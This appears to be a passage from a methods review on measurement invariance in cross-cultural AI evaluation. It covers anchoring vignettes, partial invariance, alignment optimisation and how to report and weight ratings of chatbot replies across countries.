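The method also cut the standard deviation between countries from .70 to .14 and put Turkey, Serbia and Greece slightly above India. Two questions that earlier researchers had dropped, partly for failing invariance tests, were useful. Answers to one of them, "Our society needs to be radically restructured", correlated more strongly with government quality (.72) than the whole questionnaire did.

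This is a good argument against adjusting scores mechanically, but a weaker one against requiring invariance. The adjustment method assumes that most items work the same way in most countries. Here 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed, far above the usual limit of 25%, so the method could easily perform badly.

The main objection is that bias can produce the expected correlation. Meuleman and colleagues point out that correlating country averages with an outside index assumes the averages are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues agree that researchers can misuse the standard tests, but add that results can match a theory and still be biased.

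Let $\kappa$ be a country's true average, $b$ the bias in its measured average and $W$ an outside index, such as government quality. The measured average correlates with the index at

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(\kappa, W) + \text{Cov}(b, W)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\kappa + b)\,\text{Var}(W)}}$$

Suppose all three have a variance of 1, the bias is unrelated to the true average, and the true average correlates with the index at .40.

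| How the bias relates to the index | Correlation that researchers observe |
|---|---|
| No bias at all | .40 |
| Unrelated | .28 |
| Correlated at .80 | .85 |
| Correlated at −.40 | 0 |

The third measure is badly biased, yet it predicts the index twice as well as a perfect measure would, so researchers who chose the measure with the strongest correlations with external variables would pick it. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, finds all three effects in a simulation designed to resemble their data. Shifted intercepts weakened the correlations between countries when the bias was unrelated to the construct, inflated them when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct, and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction.

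Cultural alignment scores are vulnerable to the inflating kind of bias. Researchers expect AI systems to agree most with educated people in rich Western countries, and Wightman and colleagues found that they do. If educated people also use survey scales in a way that brings their answers closer to the systems' answers, this bias will strengthen the expected pattern. The match between the results and the expectation therefore can't show how much of the pattern is real. Wightman and colleagues' check on extreme answers is more useful because it tests a specific source of bias.

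An outside criterion would be more convincing if it didn't depend on the same survey habits. If the score is meant to show whether a system suits people in a country, it should predict whether they accept its advice or keep using it. None of the three studies of alignment scores tested this. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems' stated values correlated only weakly with their other judgements or behaviour, mostly below .3. By Welzel's criterion, then, there is so far little reason to trust answers to value questions as a measure of what AI systems do.

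Kusano and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach needs many countries. Japan and the United States differ on almost any outside measure, so in a study of only those two, a link between survey scores and one such measure would prove nothing. Many alignment datasets also cover too few countries. The chatbot ratings in DICES-990, for example, come from only the United States and India, so correlations across countries cannot validate a comparison between them.

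### Bias or culture?

A disagreement about what counts as an error underlies the statistical arguments. Kusano and colleagues trace invariance testing to the selection of students and employees, where a test should give equally able people equal chances whatever their background. In that setting, any cultural influence on the score is unfair. Kusano and colleagues argue that invariance testing leads researchers who compare societies to discard the cultural influences they want to measure.

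One dispute concerns a survey question about accepting homosexuality, which nearly everyone in Libya answers negatively. Fischer and colleagues regard the answers as biased, because Libyan law punishes same-sex relationships and people may not dare to approve of a crime in public. Welzel and his co-authors think the law is part of the culture that the question should detect. Both sides can accept the same statistics, because they disagree about whether the construct is what Libyans privately think or what Libyan society allows.

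The European questionnaire asks similar questions, such as whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt as other couples, and many AI systems either refuse to answer them or support equal rights. Where disapproval of homosexuality is a social norm, the gap between people's answers and the system's reflects both what people privately think and what they are willing to say publicly. A developer who wants to know which replies would cause offence may want to measure both, but one who wants to know what advice people would welcome in private needs only their private opinions, so the norm's effect on their answers is measurement error for that purpose.

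*The mismeasure of comparability* suggests treating this as a question about causes. The paper agrees that an invariance test shouldn't decide by itself whether researchers may compare countries. It recommends that researchers state what they think makes an item behave differently and include that cause in the statistical model. It also warns that adjusting a total score for age or gender doesn't fix a problem in a single item. This applies to the European study, where reweighting the countries by 15 social characteristics would not have corrected any faulty question.

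Researchers could test whether fear explains the gap by letting a random half of respondents answer without revealing their individual answers to the interviewer. If this raises approval of gay rights much more in one country than in another, the ordinary answers understated private support in the first country, and the alignment score misstated how far people there are from the system. If approval stays the same, fear of the interviewer is a poor explanation, and the gap is more likely to be a real difference in values.

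## How to design and report an evaluation for many populations

The design of the rating task determines most of what evaluators can test later. If each reply gets only one rating on one question, or if no two countries rate the same replies, statistical analysis can't supply the missing information. Lower-cost fixes exist, but evaluators also have to include them in the design from the start.

### Collecting ratings that can be compared

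Suppose a developer wants to compare how people in eight countries rate the harmfulness of its chatbot's health advice. A design that allows this comparison has six steps.

1. **State the construct and the populations.** "Harm as people in each country judge it" needs different evidence from "injuries the advice would cause". The populations need the same precision. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 benchmarks and found that 97.1% of datasets focused on a culture's majority view. A developer that wants to make claims about older women in India has to recruit enough of them to test.

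2. **Write at least four questions for the construct.** With three, the configural step has nothing to test. Raters also need a separate place to record reactions that they might otherwise fold into "harm". Parrish and colleagues had raters score safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Giving someone a clock is physically harmless, but the Chinese phrase for it sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so a reply that recommends the gift can be safe and still inappropriate.

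3. **Give every country some of the same replies.** These link the countries' ratings. Each AI system also needs the same mix of raters.

4. **Repeat a few replies, reword a few, and randomise the order.** Repeats and rewording help to expose missing or improvised opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues add that random order helps to detect careless answering.

5. **Interview some raters in each country before the main collection.** Ask what "harmful" meant to them and which part of the reply decided their rating.

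6. **Add anchoring vignettes**, short fixed cases that everyone rates on the same scale as the replies.

Evaluators also need to know how large a gap their procedure produces between populations that don't differ. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies bias scores in different languages, reports finding no earlier study that measured this. One way to measure it is to split a single country's raters at random, treat the halves as two countries, and run the whole analysis. If the halves often differ by .15 points, a gap of .15 between real countries is weak evidence that they differ.

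### Correcting ratings with anchoring vignettes

A test of invariance can't detect that a population is stricter on every question by the same latent amount, but vignettes can if their assumptions hold.

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They then asked the same question about five fictional people who lacked clean water. One had neighbours backing a candidate who was about to win on the issue, while another couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

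In the raw answers, Mexican respondents reported having less say than Chinese respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Comparing each person's answer about themselves with their answers about the fictional people reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the fictional man who suffered in silence.

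In an alignment evaluation, the chatbot's reply takes the place of the respondent's own situation. The vignettes could describe what happened to someone who followed a chatbot's diet advice. In the mild one, the person has a headache for an afternoon. In the serious one, the person faints and spends two nights in hospital. Take the fasting plan that averaged 3.6 in country A and 2.9 in country B, with these made-up vignette ratings:

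| | Mild vignette | Fasting plan | Serious vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Country B | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

King and colleagues give a simple correction for two vignettes. Set the mild one to 0 and the serious one to 1. If $y$ is the rating of the reply and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the ratings of the vignettes, the corrected value is

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

For A this gives (3.6 − 1.6)/(4.1 − 1.6) = .80, and for B it gives (2.9 − 1.3)/(3.3 − 1.3) = .80. The whole gap of .7 points came from how the countries used the scale. (The formula is meant for one person's answers. Applying it to averages assumes that raters within a country share a scale.)

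The formula also treats ratings as continuous. For five-point ratings, King and colleagues record only where the reply's rating falls relative to the vignettes' ratings: 1 if it is below the mild one, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the two, 4 if equal to the serious one, and 5 if above it. A rater who gives the mild vignette 2, the reply 4 and the serious vignette 4 is coded 4, and so is a rater who gives them 1, 3 and 3. A rater who scores the mild vignette above the serious one may fit several codes.

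Both versions make two assumptions. *Response consistency* means each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone perceives the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error.

Response consistency should be easier to achieve with chatbot replies than in health surveys, where people may judge themselves by a different standard than they use for strangers. Vignette equivalence is the bigger problem. If the construct is harm as each country judges it, people in B may really consider two nights in hospital less harmful than people in A do. If the serious vignette's true value is .9 for them instead of 1, the fasting plan's true value in B is .9 × .80 = .72, and the correction has erased a real difference of .2 points on A's scale.

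Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested health vignettes on older people at sites in eight African and Asian countries. The method's two assumptions, response consistency and vignette equivalence, both failed between countries, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't use the vignettes to correct the comparison. The average ratings were still in the intended order at nearly every site, so correct ordering is weak evidence of vignette equivalence.

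Hirve and colleagues needed objective measures, such as how fast people walked four metres, to test response consistency. Perceived harm has no such measure, so evaluators depend more on interviews.

A larger study, *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017), used vignettes to rescale answers about teachers from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. The rescaled answers tended to be more comparable, though not completely so, and the country rankings changed substantially. Students from poorer backgrounds and those with weaker skills were more likely to put the vignettes in the wrong order, so discarding everyone who misorders them would make a sample less representative.

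Some misordering may come from how the vignettes are written. In one set from that study, the best teacher has calm students and arrives on time, while the middle one has disruptive students and arrives five minutes early. A student who cares mainly about punctuality could reasonably swap them. It is safer to vary only one characteristic within a set.

*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a trade-off in how much detail to include. Specific descriptions help people understand a case in the same way, but can make respondents see the person described as less like them. That threatens response consistency, the assumption that people judge the vignettes and themselves by the same standard. In a chatbot evaluation, raters are more likely to apply the same standard to vignettes and real replies if the two resemble each other.

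*Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four vignettes for a five-point scale, so that one could fall between each pair of neighbouring options. Not everyone has to rate every vignette, because King and colleagues developed a statistical model that estimates thresholds from a random subsample and applies them to similar people in the main sample.

### When exact invariance fails

With eight countries and several questions, some loadings or intercepts will almost certainly differ. Researchers have three main ways to continue.

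*Partial invariance* lets the faulty items differ between groups and holds the rest equal. Researchers usually find the faulty items by removing equality constraints one at a time. For each constraint, the software estimates how much chi-square would fall if that constraint were removed. The researcher removes the one with the largest expected fall, refits the model, and repeats until no expected fall exceeds 3.84, the 5% significance cutoff for a single constraint.

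The search for items that differ between groups can pick the wrong ones. Lai, Liu and Tse (2021), in *Adjusting for partial invariance in latent parameter estimation*, give the example of a four-item scale with one faulty item and no true difference between two groups. If the search finds the faulty item 80% of the time and otherwise leads to an estimated difference of .2, the average error is 20% × .2 = .04. The usual margins of error don't account for the chance that the search picked the wrong item. With 20 items and four groups, there are 60 intercept constraints to keep or remove, which makes 2⁶⁰ possible combinations. In their simulations, searching worked reasonably well when no more than a third of the parameters differed.

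Evaluators who use partial invariance should check whether it changes the specific claim they want to make. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) tested a seven-item questionnaire about AI agents in online dating in two languages. Two items about the receiving side failed the invariance test. Letting these items differ between languages barely changed the main results, including the gender differences. But it raised the English-language group's latent average on the receiving side to .20, where the fully constrained model had found almost no language difference. Two effects had cancelled out in the constrained model, so a study of language differences that relied on it would have reached the wrong conclusion.

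*Approximate Bayesian invariance* lets every loading and intercept differ slightly between groups. The researcher specifies in advance that these differences have a mean of zero and a small variance. With a variance of .01, about 95% of differences should fall within .2 of zero, and with a variance of .05, within about .44. Byrne and van de Vijver (2017), in *The maximum likelihood alignment approach to testing for approximate measurement invariance*, note that there is no established rule for how small the variance should be. The method is better suited to many small differences than to a large difference caused by one badly translated question.

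*Alignment optimisation* starts from the configural model, in which each group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses each group's latent average and variance to make the remaining differences as small as possible, using a penalty for each difference $x$:

$$f(x) = \sqrt{\sqrt{x^2 + .01}}$$

The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the method tends to produce a few large differences rather than many medium ones. In the example with four harm questions, people in B answer the refusal question .8 points higher. If the countries have the same latent average, the intercept differences are 0, 0, 0 and .8, and the penalties total 1.85. If people in B perceive 1.14 units more harm, the absolute differences are 1.14, .91, 1.03 and 0, and the penalties total 3.36. The method therefore estimates nearly equal latent averages.

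As with anchor items, that is the right answer only if most of the questions are sound.

| Option | Main assumption | Number of groups | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial invariance | Researchers can identify the faulty items | Best with a few | Searches are unstable in samples of about 400 or fewer |
| Approximate Bayesian invariance | Differences are small and centre on zero | Few or many | No settled minimum, but small samples depend more on the chosen variance |
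| Alignment optimisation | Most parameters are nearly equal, with a few large exceptions | 2 to about 100 | Simulations with 100 per group worked well with many groups, less well with few |

The last column counts people rather than ratings. Lai and colleagues found that alignment optimisation performed best overall even with two or four groups, and that a Bayesian version did best with small samples or unreliable questions. None of the three options can detect a uniform shift in severity, so they don't replace vignettes.

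### Alignment optimisation in 27 countries

Byrne and van de Vijver applied the method to a questionnaire about family values that 5,482 students in 27 countries had answered. Fourteen items measured two latent variables, family hierarchy and family relationships. The ordinary approach failed at the first step because the configural model fit poorly, with a CFI of .869, and the researchers found 108 places where it didn't match the data.

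Alignment optimisation flagged 7 of the 378 loadings (1.85%) and 65 of the 378 intercepts (17.2%). Both shares are below the usual limit of 25%, so Byrne and van de Vijver concluded they could trust the comparison of latent averages. The intercept for "Children should take care of elderly parents" differed in 11 countries. Two other items, about teaching proper behaviour and respecting grandparents, showed no significant differences in any country.

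The conclusion is too confident. Rudnev (2019), in *Alignment method for measurement invariance*, calls an acceptable configural model crucial, and alignment optimisation doesn't improve that model's fit. The CFI of .869 is below even the lenient standard of .90. Differences are also hard to detect in small groups. Ukraine had no flagged parameters, but it had only 65 students, so this may be due more to the small sample than to a real absence of differences.

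The adjusted averages correlated at .99 and .98 with the plain ones, so the adjustment hardly changed the countries' relative positions. These correlations don't rule out a uniform bias, because it would be present in both sets of averages.

Sample size may also explain a result from an international survey of schools. Sandoval-Hernández, Carrasco and Eryilmaz, in *A critical evaluation of alignment optimization for improving cross-national comparability*, found that all the scales for head teachers met the alignment criteria, while many of those for teachers failed. The survey covered 48 education systems, with an average of about 270 head teachers and 5,400 teachers in each. Head teachers may really have answered more uniformly, but their smaller samples also made differences among them much harder to detect.

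### Deciding what to report

The test results determine which comparisons evaluators can defend:

| Result | What to report | Whether to pool |
|---|---|---|
| No usable test, for example because there was only one question | Each group's results, with a statement that comparability is unknown | No cross-group claim about levels |
| Different structure | Separate scores, named after what each group judged | No |
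| Same structure, different loadings | Comparisons of AI systems within each group | No |
| Equal loadings, some different intercepts | Adjusted group averages, with the results under other plausible adjustments | Only with the adjustment, or to rank systems that have the same mix of raters |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | Group averages and a pooled score | Yes, with stated group weights |

If most of the intercepts differ, evaluators can no longer rely on the fourth row to compare group averages, because too few items remain to link the groups. They can still compare the gap between two systems across countries.

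Readers can check these decisions only if evaluators publish the wording in each language, the number of raters per group, the model fit at every step and the items they allowed to differ between groups. Readers also need each group's results beside any pooled score.

Even full invariance does not determine how to weight the groups. Suppose people in country A perceive a harm of 1.0 in system P and 1.6 in system Q, while people in country B perceive 2.4 in P and 1.7 in Q. With equal weights, Q is slightly less harmful (1.65 against 1.70). If 80% of users live in A and countries are weighted by their share of users, P is less harmful (1.28 against 1.62). A developer who wants to protect the worse-affected country would choose Q, since its worst result is 1.7 and P's is 2.4. All three rules use the same measurements, so choosing between them is an ethical decision.

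### What the three pluralistic aims require

Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The level of invariance a claim requires depends on which of these it concerns and whether it compares groups.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the aims by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. For Overton pluralism, the range of views might include expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access. Evaluators can ask supporters of each position whether the answer states their view fairly. Checking that every view appears requires only configural invariance, meaning that the groups understand "states my view fairly" in the same way. Claiming that the system represents one group's view better than another's requires scalar invariance.

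In an evaluation of steerable pluralism, a user might ask the system to give priority to people with limited mobility. Members of that group can compare steered and unsteered answers without any comparison across groups. Metric invariance is enough to test whether steering helps one group more than another, but comparing how faithful the steered answers are across groups requires scalar invariance.

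Distributional pluralism is the most demanding aim because the two groups being compared are the system and the people, and every threshold between answer options has to match across them. Suppose 30% of people strongly support a policy, but half of them avoid the top of any scale. The survey then records 15%, and a system that chooses "strongly agree" 30% of the time appears to be off by 15 points even though its share is correct. Concrete options such as "expand with exemptions" should reduce this problem, because they leave less room for differences in scale use than "strongly agree" does.

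Developers need this invariance if they claim that a model matches people's opinions, but not if they only want it to reproduce the survey's answers, including respondents' answering habits.

### Keeping harms that only one culture recognises

Deleting every item that fails an invariance test can remove the harms that a multicultural evaluation is supposed to find. In four harm datasets, between a tenth and a seventh of items seemed unsafe to only one cultural quadrant, and an invariance test is likely to flag these items.

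Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, 12 of which only people in country B consider dangerous. A system handles the other 88 safely and fails all 12, so it scores 88%. If the evaluators delete the 12 flagged prompts, its score rises to 100%, but the system is no safer for people in B.

Parrish and colleagues argue that existing global benchmarks filter out regional disagreement to preserve consensus. Their own prompts about packing products such as e-cigarettes, which are illegal in Singapore, should produce different results across countries.

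Deleting flagged items would also remove a large share of the questions in translated benchmarks, where tests flagged between a third and a half of the questions examined. Rudnev advises researchers to drop items or groups only for substantive reasons, so they need to find out why an item failed. If the translation is wrong, evaluators can correct it and collect new ratings. If the item describes a local harm, it may still be one of the most important prompts in the benchmark. Evaluators can stop using it as an anchor to link the countries but keep it in the evaluation, with a separate score from local raters.

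### Keeping the cost down

One objection is that few teams have the resources to do all this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks are resource-intensive, but argue that even small sets of repeated items are informative. They don't say how much checking is enough.

A subsample of raters can do most of the extra work. Suppose 400 people in each country each rate 30 replies on one question, which gives 12,000 answers per country. A random 100 of them also answer three more questions about six shared replies, rate four vignettes, and rate two replies again. This adds 24 answers per person in the subsample, or 2,400 per country, a 20% increase not counting interviews and translation. A hundred people is near the low end of what the simulations support, so a comparison of only two or three countries would need a larger subsample.

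Spending the same money on more ordinary ratings would reduce random error but not any differences in how countries use the scale. Teams that can't afford the subsample can still rank AI systems separately within each country.
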